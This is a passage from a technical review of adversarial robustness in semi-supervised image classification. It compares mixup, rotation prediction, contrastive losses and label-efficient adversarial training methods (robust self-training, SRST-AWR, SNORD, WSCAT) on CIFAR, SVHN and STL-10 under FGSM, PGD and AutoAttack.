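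which is the first image moved part of the way towards the second. Mixup therefore trains on perturbed images, although the perturbations are large and point towards other photographs instead of towards the nearest error.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, worked out what this does to the loss. To second order in 1 − λ, the mixup loss equals the ordinary loss plus three terms that depend on the slope and curvature of the network's output with respect to the pixels. For a two-class network with piecewise linear units, they prove that this approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximate adversarial loss, the loss after the worst perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d. Here d is the number of inputs, and

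ε = R × c × average of (1 − λ)

R is the smallest absolute cosine between any training image and the gradient of the output at that image, and c is a lower bound on the typical size of a pixel value. A low mixup loss thus guarantees a low adversarial loss within that distance, which also covers every change of up to ε per pixel value.

How large is ε for a CIFAR image? If mixup draws λ uniformly, the average in the formula, which the proof takes over a reweighted distribution, is 1/3. Take c = 0.5, which is generous for pixel values from 0 to 1. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Then

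ε ≈ 0.018 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.003

or about three quarters of a grey level. To cover 8/255, the cosine would have to be at least 0.19 for every training image. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the cosines grow during training, but their smallest one was still only 0.06, on artificial data with ten inputs, where high cosines are much easier to reach. The guarantee also concerns training images and an approximation of the loss, so it promises little about test images under an eight-level attack.

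Their experimental result is consistent with this reading. On SVHN, ordinary training with mixup gave much higher accuracy under FGSM than training without it. They conclude that mixup alone can help against small, mostly single-step attacks, and leave PGD to future work. The original *mixup* experiments found no protection against an iterative white-box attack, although they did find smaller gradients at points between CIFAR-10 training images. Smaller gradients don't protect a classifier if the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks along with them.

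Mixup may explain ReMixMatch's 4-point gain, but the evidence is weak. ReMixMatch showed a small gain under white-box FGSM and none under transferred PGD, as one would expect from mixup. However, MixMatch also uses mixup, and it did no better than FixMatch in the one-step attacks by Yang, Kim and Kim.

In Rebuffi and colleagues' tests of adversarial training, mixup raised accuracy under attack by about one point, and only when combined with weight averaging. It worked best when one image dominated the blend, and heavier blending lowered accuracy under attack.

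### Rotation prediction

A network can often recognise a zebra by its stripes, but stripes alone do not reveal whether the zebra is upside down. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, reasoned that predicting rotations should therefore push a network towards shape and away from texture, which is easier to disturb. They added the same four-way rotation task that ReMixMatch uses, with the same weight of 0.5, to adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

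| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | White-box PGD, 20 or 100 steps, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 84.2 | 44.8 |
| Adversarial with rotation prediction | 83.5 | 50.4 |

The 5.6-point gain is substantial, and it did not disappear when Hendrycks and colleagues used an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. But the gain depends on the baseline, and it shrank to 1.2 points when they added rotations to TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability.

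*On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) reports that a self-supervised loss improves robustness to small perturbations but can reduce robustness to larger ones. It reports the best results when that loss is also used to compute the training perturbations, a step Hendrycks and colleagues had found optional.

None of this shows that rotation prediction helps ReMixMatch withstand adversarial perturbations, because ReMixMatch has no adversarial training. For ordinary training, Hendrycks and colleagues report results only on corruptions such as blur, noise and snow, where rotation prediction raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9%. A classifier without adversarial training could improve that much on corrupted images and still have 0% accuracy under PGD.

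### Similarity and contrastive objectives

SimMatch's resemblance loss is related to contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised learning that gives two altered copies of one photograph similar embeddings and pushes the embeddings of different photographs apart. Çağatan and colleagues compared a supervised network with seven self-supervised ones, two of which (MoCo v3 and SimCLR) are contrastive. All eight had the same architecture and ordinary training. The researchers averaged accuracy over 34 attacks, 18 that compute a separate perturbation for each image and 16 that use a single pattern for all images.

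| Network | Clean (%) | Average over 34 attacks (%) | FGSM, ε = 0.25 (%) | PGD, 40 steps, ε = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 42.7 | 0.8 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 39.4 | 0.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 42.4 | 1.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 1.2 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 38.8 | 0.3 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 0.1 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 24.7 | 0.1 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 24.3 | 0.2 |

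Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks are generally more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet. On average across attacks, MoCo v3 lost 46% of its clean accuracy and the supervised network lost 55%, but SwAV lost 57%. In absolute terms, only four of the seven self-supervised networks beat the supervised one. The average includes very weak attacks, such as one that changes a single pixel and leaves the supervised network at 73.3% accuracy. Under PGD with a change of what must be one grey level, all eight networks have close to zero accuracy.

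The ranking also depends on the dataset. With a linear classifier on top of the frozen networks, the supervised network lost the smallest share of its accuracy under FGSM on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10 it lost 53%, while the others lost 58% to 79%. After further training of all the weights, which is closer to how SimMatch learns, the supervised network lost the largest share on CIFAR-10 but one of the smaller shares on CIFAR-100.

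Earlier studies found contrastive networks more vulnerable than supervised ones. Çağatan and colleagues cite Gupta and colleagues, who traced this to embeddings spread evenly over a sphere and to false negatives, pairs of photographs of the same class that training wrongly pushes apart. The new results show no consistent effect of contrastive training, since MoCo v3 and SimCLR, both contrastive, are at opposite ends of the table. False negatives should matter less for SimMatch, because it compares images with labelled ones and adjusts the weights by class.

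Details of the network seem to matter more than the method's family. The average drop was 71% for the first version of MoCo, 52% for the second and 46% for the third. Çağatan and colleagues credit the extra layers the later versions use to compute their loss, and momentum, which means keeping a second copy of the network with slowly averaged weights. Momentum is a doubtful explanation because the first and least robust version already had it.

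A CIFAR-10 result for self-supervised networks bears directly on SimMatch's white-box figure. Raising ε from 0.25 to 1 under FGSM lowered the supervised network's accuracy from 42.8% to 29.7%, as expected, but raised SimCLR's from 37.9% to 59.9%. Accuracy also rose for the other self-supervised networks. PGD at ε = 1 left all of them at essentially zero. FGSM's single large step evidently overshot the errors that smaller steps found. A training objective based on similarity can therefore make a network look robust to FGSM when it isn't.

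### Why might SimMatch lead?

The resemblance loss could make SimMatch's features smoother, because it applies to every unlabelled image and uses a whole pattern of similarities instead of only the top class. Smoother features would give SimMatch a lead under both transferred and white-box attacks.

SimMatch leads FixMatch by 5 points under transferred FGSM and by 16 under white-box FGSM. If the lead arose because SimMatch's gradients differ more than FixMatch's from those of the surrogate, which learned from labels alone, it would appear under transfer but not when the attacker uses SimMatch's own gradients. SimMatch's gradients also seem closer to the surrogate's than FixMatch's do, because the earlier estimate from these figures gives the transferred step a relative strength of 0.66 against SimMatch and 0.45 against FixMatch.

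The estimate depends on the white-box figure, though, and gradient masking or a sharply curved loss surface may have inflated that figure. Suppose a white-box step that worked properly left SimMatch with the same share of its clean accuracy as FixMatch, 30%. The relative strength of the transferred step would then be

ln 0.632 / ln 0.301 = 0.38

where 0.632 is SimMatch's retention under transferred FGSM. That is below FixMatch's 0.45, and the conclusion about alignment reverses. A misleading white-box test and unfamiliar gradients could together account for the whole lead, without any smoother features.

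Gradient masking cannot be the only explanation, because SimMatch still leads by 6.3 points under transferred PGD-10, an attack that never uses the target's gradient. Slightly higher clean accuracy may contribute, since it probably goes with larger margins, but ReMixMatch is a point more accurate than FixMatch and gained no robustness. The transferred lead is probably real for this surrogate, but the 16-point white-box lead is much less trustworthy because FGSM badly overestimated the robustness of the self-supervised networks and Mean Teacher.

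### The missing ablation

A direct test would train SimMatch without its resemblance loss. Removing that loss leaves the embedding output without a training signal, so the stored embeddings would no longer be a sensible basis for correcting the class target. The same run should therefore drop that correction as well. Three versions would be enough:

| Version | Distribution alignment | Resemblance loss | Correction of the class target |
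|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced SimMatch | Yes | No | No |
| SimMatch with an uncorrected class target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full SimMatch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three versions should use the same labelled images and the same random seeds. If accuracy varies by 1.0 point between runs, four runs of each version would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference would take sixteen runs of each.

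The surrogates for the transferred attacks should include supervised networks with different seeds and architectures, one FixMatch network and one SimMatch network. The white-box attacks should include AutoAttack and PGD with many steps and restarts, both at perturbation sizes of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The small sizes matter because all three versions may have zero accuracy at 8/255, which would hide any difference between them.

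If the resemblance loss makes features smoother, full SimMatch should beat the reduced version under AutoAttack at one or two grey levels. If SimMatch's gradients merely differ from the surrogate's, that lead should vanish, and a surrogate trained with SimMatch should also remove most of the lead under transferred attacks. If the white-box accuracy of 39.33% is an artefact of FGSM, many-step PGD at 8/255 should bring it close to zero. The PGD test needs no new training because Jo and colleagues already have the SimMatch classifier's weights.

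## How can a classifier with few labels be made robust?

Adversarial training can give a classifier real resistance to perturbations of 8/255 even when people have labelled only a few thousand images, or fewer than a hundred on CIFAR-10. The training needs far more labelled images than that, but another network can label most of them. A network trained with FixMatch labels them well, although it is not robust itself.

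### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

minimum over θ of the average of [maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x]

Finding the inner maximum is the attack, and finding the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For each batch of images, they computed perturbations against the current weights, then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each update changes the network slightly, so a fixed set of adversarial images would soon be out of date.

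For example, the linear cat and dog classifier gives the cat picture a score of 0.3, and the worst perturbation with ε = 0.1 lowers it by 0.35, to −0.05. Doubling the score function raises the clean score to 0.6, which lowers the ordinary loss, but it also moves the worst score to −0.10, which raises the adversarial loss. To get the picture right everywhere in the box, training has to raise the ratio of the score to the sum of the absolute weights, which is the picture's distance from the class boundary.

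Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes eleven gradient computations per weight update, while ordinary training takes one. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports CIFAR-10 timings that agree well with this ratio. On the same kind of network, a hundred passes over 50,000 images took about 55 minutes with ordinary training and 10.7 hours with adversarial training.

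### Accuracy and stability as separate terms

Mądry and colleagues' loss needs the correct class of every image. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs it for only one of two terms:

loss = H(y, p(x)) + λ × maximum of KL(p(x), p(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x

The first term of the loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed images. It measures how stable the predictions are and needs no labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. Virtual adversarial training uses a similar term but a weaker search for the perturbation. The two terms are surrogates for the natural risk and the boundary risk, and λ sets their relative weight.

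Extra images matter more in robust training than in ordinary training. Zhang, Wu and Yang trained networks on only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and their supplement gives results for the same architecture with all 50,000. The smaller set lowered clean accuracy from 96.2% to 78.9% in ordinary training and from 84.7% to 59.0% in robust training with TRADES. It also lowered the TRADES networks' accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 52.9% to 25.4%.

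Adding unlabelled images to the stability term is not enough to compensate for having few labels. A network that classifies every picture as "truck" is perfectly stable, so only its errors on the labelled images are penalised. Yang, Kong and Kim report that TRADES performs poorly when applied directly in this way.

The two terms can also conflict. Suppose a faint texture identifies the class of 98% of images but an attacker can reverse it within the box, while shape identifies the class of 90% and the attacker cannot change it. A network that relies on texture has 98% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that relies on shape has 90% clean and robust accuracy. The first term favours texture and the second favours shape, so increasing λ raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. More data would not remove this conflict, but it can reduce the part of the measured trade-off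 that comes from learning either pattern badly.

### Robust self-training

In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues found a way to give the unlabelled images a part in both terms. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a first network, the labeller, on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
2. Let it assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a second network on all the images with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as true.

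Jonathan Uesato, Jean-Baptiste Alayrac and colleagues published a closely related method the same year. Their UAT++ version computes the cross-entropy on the perturbed image instead of the clean one and adds a stability term.

Carmon and colleagues used all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, so they had no shortage of labels, and added 500,000 similar images from a larger collection. When Ghosh and colleagues reran this set-up with ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.2% to 58.6%. Since both rose, at least part of the usual trade-off between them was due to a shortage of data.

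The labeller doesn't need to be robust, because it is given only clean images and the second network is trained on perturbations computed against itself. A FixMatch classifier with zero accuracy under AutoAttack can therefore be an excellent labeller. Carmon and colleagues trained their labeller on the labelled images alone, which works with 50,000 labels but much less well with 4,000.

### FixMatch as the labeller

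Yang, Kong and Kim measured how much better FixMatch is at labelling. The table gives the clean test accuracy of their labellers, in percent.

| Dataset and labels | Labeller trained on labelled images only | FixMatch labeller |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 81.82 | 95.87 |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | 45.96 | 64.82 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 83.50 | 97.11 |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 56.60 | 92.46 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the first labeller with the second raised the accuracy of robust self-training from 79.8% to 83.4% on clean images and from 46.7% to 49.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255. UAT++ gained similar amounts.

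SRST-AWR (semi-supervised robust self-training with adaptively weighted regularisation) makes two further changes. One is using the FixMatch labeller's class probabilities as soft labels, so an image that could be an otter or a beaver is labelled as partly each. With hard labels, accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.7 points lower.

The other change gives each unlabelled image its own weight in the stability term. Let the agreement between two predictions be Σ p(c)p′(c), which is 1 when both put all their probability on the same class. The weight is then

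½ × agreement(labeller, network on x) + ½ × (1 − agreement(labeller, network on x′))

Suppose the labeller assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "otter" and 0.1 to "beaver", and for the clean picture, the network assigns them 0.8 and 0.2. Their agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If the perturbation changes the network's probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the agreement falls to 0.34 and the image's weight is 0.70. If it changes them only to 0.75 and 0.25, the weight is 0.52. Training therefore emphasizes images that the network probably classifies correctly until they are perturbed, which are the images that make up the boundary risk. With only 500 CIFAR-10 labels, this weighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.9% to 50.8%.

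Yang, Kong and Kim's main claim is that training with 8% of the CIFAR-10 labels can match full supervision. All the networks in the table are WRN-28-5s, and ε is 8/255.

| Method | Labels | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 50,000 | 85.96 | 50.84 |
| TRADES | 50,000 | 83.90 | 51.72 |
| SRST-AWR | 4,000 | 84.56 | 51.72 |
| SRST-AWR | 6,000 | 86.06 | 51.88 |
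| The same weighted loss, no labeller needed | 50,000 | 87.01 | 51.97 |

The last row is the most demanding comparison, because TRADES lacks the improved loss. Even in that row, removing 92% of the labels lowers clean accuracy by only 2.5 points and barely reduces robustness, which supports the claim well for this dataset and network.

Yang, Kong and Kim say in one place that they chose the final weights by accuracy under PGD on the test set, and later that they used the validation set. Using the test set would inflate the results slightly. They also report exactly the same three accuracies and error margins for a stronger supervised baseline, TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, as for SRST-AWR with 4,000 labels. This is almost certainly a copying error, so these figures can't be used to compare the two methods. With full supervision and weight perturbation added to their own loss,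 they reached 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, about two points above the best result with few labels.

Their tests also help to settle an earlier doubt about ARMOURED, the group of networks with high accuracy under PGD, by showing that much of its apparent advantage came from attacks that failed. A version that includes adversarial training had 55.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD but only 35.2% under AutoAttack. SRST-AWR, on a network of the same size, fell only from 52.4% to 47.4%.

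### What wrong pseudo-labels cost

FixMatch labels about 96% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but mistakes are common on CIFAR-100. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of those mistakes. As the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 30% to around 50%, the robust network's clean accuracy fell by about 30% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by about 20%. These must be relative falls, since accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 is only around 25% to begin with. The choice of labeller can determine roughly where in that range the share of wrong pseudo-labels falls. With 4,000 labels, Yang, Kong and Kim's FixMatch labeller was wrong on 35% of test images, and their labeller trained without unlabelled images was wrong on 54%.

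Wu and colleagues' method, SNORD, starts from a labeller, for which they used FixMatch in their experiments and suggest ReMixMatch as an alternative. They change the targets in two ways. The labeller keeps learning while the robust network trains, so the pseudo-labels improve over time. Each target is also an equal mixture of the labeller's probabilities and a hard label. For a labelled image, the hard label is the true class, and for an unlabelled image, it is a class drawn at random according to the labeller's probabilities.

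For the otter picture at 0.9 and 0.1, the draw gives "otter" nine times in ten and a target of 0.95 and 0.05. One time in ten it gives "beaver" and a target of 0.45 and 0.55. Averaged over many draws, the target for "otter" is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

which is the labeller's own probability. Wu and colleagues describe this step as a form of sharpening, but on unlabelled images it sharpens nothing on average. Because cross-entropy is proportional to the target, random draws push the network in the same average direction as plain soft labels, with some noise added. They found that drawing the class worked better than always taking the most likely one. That makes sense, because always taking the top class would make every mistake of the labeller more emphatic.

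The labeller accounts for nearly all of SNORD's improvement, as their ablation shows:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 1% of labels: clean / AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, 5% of labels: clean / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labeller | 55.58 / 31.68 | 33.90 / 14.47 |
| FixMatch labeller | 79.91 / 48.72 | 48.57 / 22.78 |
| FixMatch labeller, mixed targets, continued learning | 80.60 / 49.47 | 48.29 / 23.42 |

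Wu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255 throughout. On CIFAR-10, going from 90 to 4,500 labels raised clean accuracy from 76.8% to 82.7% but barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack, which went from 49.7% to 49.1%. Something else, perhaps the size of the network or the number of images, seems to limit robustness there. On CIFAR-100, going from 450 to 4,500 labels raised clean accuracy from 35.4% to 52.0% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.0% to 23.9%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, 20% of the labels gave 46.8% clean accuracy and 16.7% under AutoAttack, close to the 48.5% and 17.4% that TRADES reached with all of them.

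### Stronger perturbations and fewer images

WSCAT, or weakly supervised contrastive adversarial training, is the method that Zhang, Wu and Yang proposed in 2025. It changes the perturbations used in training. An attack on the stability term may alter one brittle pattern, such as a texture, and leave others intact, so the network can go on relying on those. WSCAT therefore searches for perturbations that maximise

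KL(p(x), p(x′)) + β × contrastive loss

where the contrastive loss is high when the embedding of the perturbed image is unlike those of images that the network currently puts in the same class. The hope is that such a perturbation disturbs more of the brittle patterns at once. Mean Teacher supplies the pseudo-labels.

With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, WSCAT reached 80.9% accuracy on clean images and 52.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.2% and 42.9% for robust self-training. When WSCAT used the ordinary labeller from robust self-training, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.0%, so roughly five points of the nine-point gain came from the new perturbations and four from Mean Teacher's better labels.

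With all 50,000 labels, the same kind of perturbation raised a WRN-28-10's accuracy under PGD from 56.3% to 59.7%, but accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, stayed at 52.9%, according to the supplement. The gain with few labels did not disappear under AutoAttack, but PGD figures probably overstate WSCAT's robustness.

The next table collects the results for all three methods under AutoAttack at 8/255, along with two independent runs of robust self-training.

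| Dataset | Method and source | Labels | Network | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust self-training, Yang, Kong and Kim | 4,000 | WRN-28-5 | 79.77 | 46.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust self-training, Zhang, Wu and Yang | 4,000 | WRN-28-10 | 73.22 | 42.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | SRST-AWR | 4,000 | WRN-28-5 | 84.56 | 51.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNORD | 4,500 | ResNet-18 | 82.73 | 49.14 |
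| CIFAR-10 | WSCAT | 4,000 | WRN-28-10 | 80.93 | 52.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | SRST-AWR | 4,000 | WRN-28-8 | 54.25 | 25.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNORD | 4,500 | ResNet-18 | 52.03 | 23.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | WSCAT | 10,000 | WRN-28-10 | 55.14 | 21.87 |

A gap of a few points between papers means little, as the first two rows show. Both groups used the same method and number of labels, and the second used a larger network, yet its results are 6.6 points lower on clean images and 3.8 points lower under attack. Zhang, Wu and Yang set aside a fifth of their labelled images for tuning, which may explain some of this. On CIFAR-10, the three newer methods are too close to rank. On CIFAR-100, WSCAT has lower accuracy under attack than SRST-AWR despite having two and a half times as many labels. Labeller accuracy does not explain this, because WSCAT's Mean Teacher classified 66.8% of clean test images correctly and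 SRST-AWR's FixMatch 64.8%.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether all the unlabelled images are necessary. Their best selection method clusters the labeller's embeddings and selects images almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres. These images probably lie near a class boundary, so the method adds some random ones to keep training from concentrating on boundaries alone. With all CIFAR-10 labels and 20% of the 500,000 extra images chosen this way, a network reached 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 58.6% using all the extra images and 54.2% using a random 20%.

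Training time fell from 28.5 to 14.8 hours, but mostly because training stopped after 100 passes instead of 200. Stopping early with the full set gave 57.6%. The selection saves storage and, for synthetic images, the effort of making them, but here it adds little speed beyond what early stopping provides.

When the method was tested with few labels, a more accurate labeller made the final network only slightly more robust. One labeller was CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and text from the internet, which had 86.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 however many labels were available. With 1% of the labels, CLIP was eight points more accurate than the alternative labeller, but using it raised the final network's accuracy under PGD only from 39.8% to 40.5%. With CLIP still as the labeller, accuracy under PGD rose to 43.2% with 10% of the labels, 47.7% with 20% and 57.4% with all of them.

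Robustness therefore changed even though the labeller's quality stayed constant. Ghosh and colleagues added only about 50,000 selected images from outside CIFAR-10, and they do not mention using the CIFAR-10 images whose labels they withheld. With fewer labels, they probably also had fewer CIFAR-10 images to train on. SNORD kept those images as unlabelled data, which may be why its robustness stayed about the same. Another possible problem is that a labeller is most likely to mislabel images near a decision boundary.

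### Defending Pseudo-Label itself

After attacking the five semi-supervised methods, Jo and colleagues tried adversarial training as a defence for the weakest, Pseudo-Label. They trained it on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels and computed perturbations from the labelled images, the unlabelled images or both. Perturbing only the unlabelled images gave the best robustness, which is encouraging when labels are scarce. However, they show the result only as curves, without stating the accuracies, and it is not obvious why adding the labelled images should hurt. The network may have seen each labelled image too often and learned to resist perturbations of those particular images.

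More accurate labellers led to more robust classifiers, in line with the results for SRST-AWR and SNORD. Robustness then declined as training went on, so Jo and colleagues recommend stopping early. This looks like the robust overfitting that Rebuffi and colleagues addressed with weight averaging. Jo and colleagues' stopping rule, as written, picks the weights with the lowest loss on clean validation images, which may not be the most robust weights. Measuring accuracy under PGD on the validation images, as Wu and colleagues did, tracks robustness directly.

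Jo and colleagues conclude that the two techniques also make object detectors and segmentation models more robust, but the defence experiment they describe covers only image classification with Pseudo-Label.

### The price in clean accuracy

The clearest way to measure how much robustness reduces accuracy on unperturbed images is to compare an ordinary and a robust classifier from the same group, on the same dataset with the same labels. The ordinary classifier is FixMatch in the first four rows, Mean Teacher in the next two, and supervised training in the last two. AutoAttack uses ε = 8/255 throughout.

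| Source | Dataset and labels | Clean, ordinary (%) | Clean, robust (%) | Points lost | AutoAttack, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Kong and Kim | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 95.87 | 84.56 | 11.31 | 51.72 |
| Yang, Kong and Kim | CIFAR-100, 4,000 | 64.82 | 54.25 | 10.57 | 25.58 |
| Yang, Kong and Kim | SVHN, 1,000 | 97.11 | 91.86 | 5.25 | 50.84 |
| Yang, Kong and Kim | STL-10, 1,000 | 92.46 | 89.61 | 2.85 | 69.99 |
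| Zhang, Wu and Yang | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 87.97 | 80.93 | 7.04 | 52.23 |
| Zhang, Wu and Yang | CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 66.76 | 55.14 | 11.62 | 21.87 |
| Zhang, Wu and Yang | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 96.23 | 84.18 | 12.05 | 52.91 |
| Zhang, Wu and Yang | CIFAR-100, 50,000 | 78.62 | 59.71 | 18.91 | 27.46 |

On the CIFAR datasets, making a classifier robust lowers its clean accuracy by 7 to 12 points when labels are few. The drop is larger with full supervision, mainly because the ordinary classifier starts with higher clean accuracy. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises from essentially zero to about 52% on CIFAR-10, but reaches only 22% to 26% on CIFAR-100. The STL-10 row is less certain because Yang, Kong and Kim report a different AutoAttack accuracy, 72.5%, in another table for what appears to be the same experiment. Researchers are still trying to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment*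 (2026), for instance, is about harmonising clean accuracy and robustness in adversarial training.

Whether adversarial training is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on the attacker. With 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100, SimMatch classified 79.2% of clean images correctly, and 51.6% under the transferred PGD-100 attack. WSCAT, which is adversarially trained, classified only 55.1% of clean images correctly with the same number of labels. Unless the perturbations happened to correct some of its mistakes, it could beat SimMatch by at most about four points under that attack, while being 24 points less accurate on clean images. Adversarial training is worth the loss against an attacker who has the network's weights, or who builds a much better surrogate than Jo and colleagues did.
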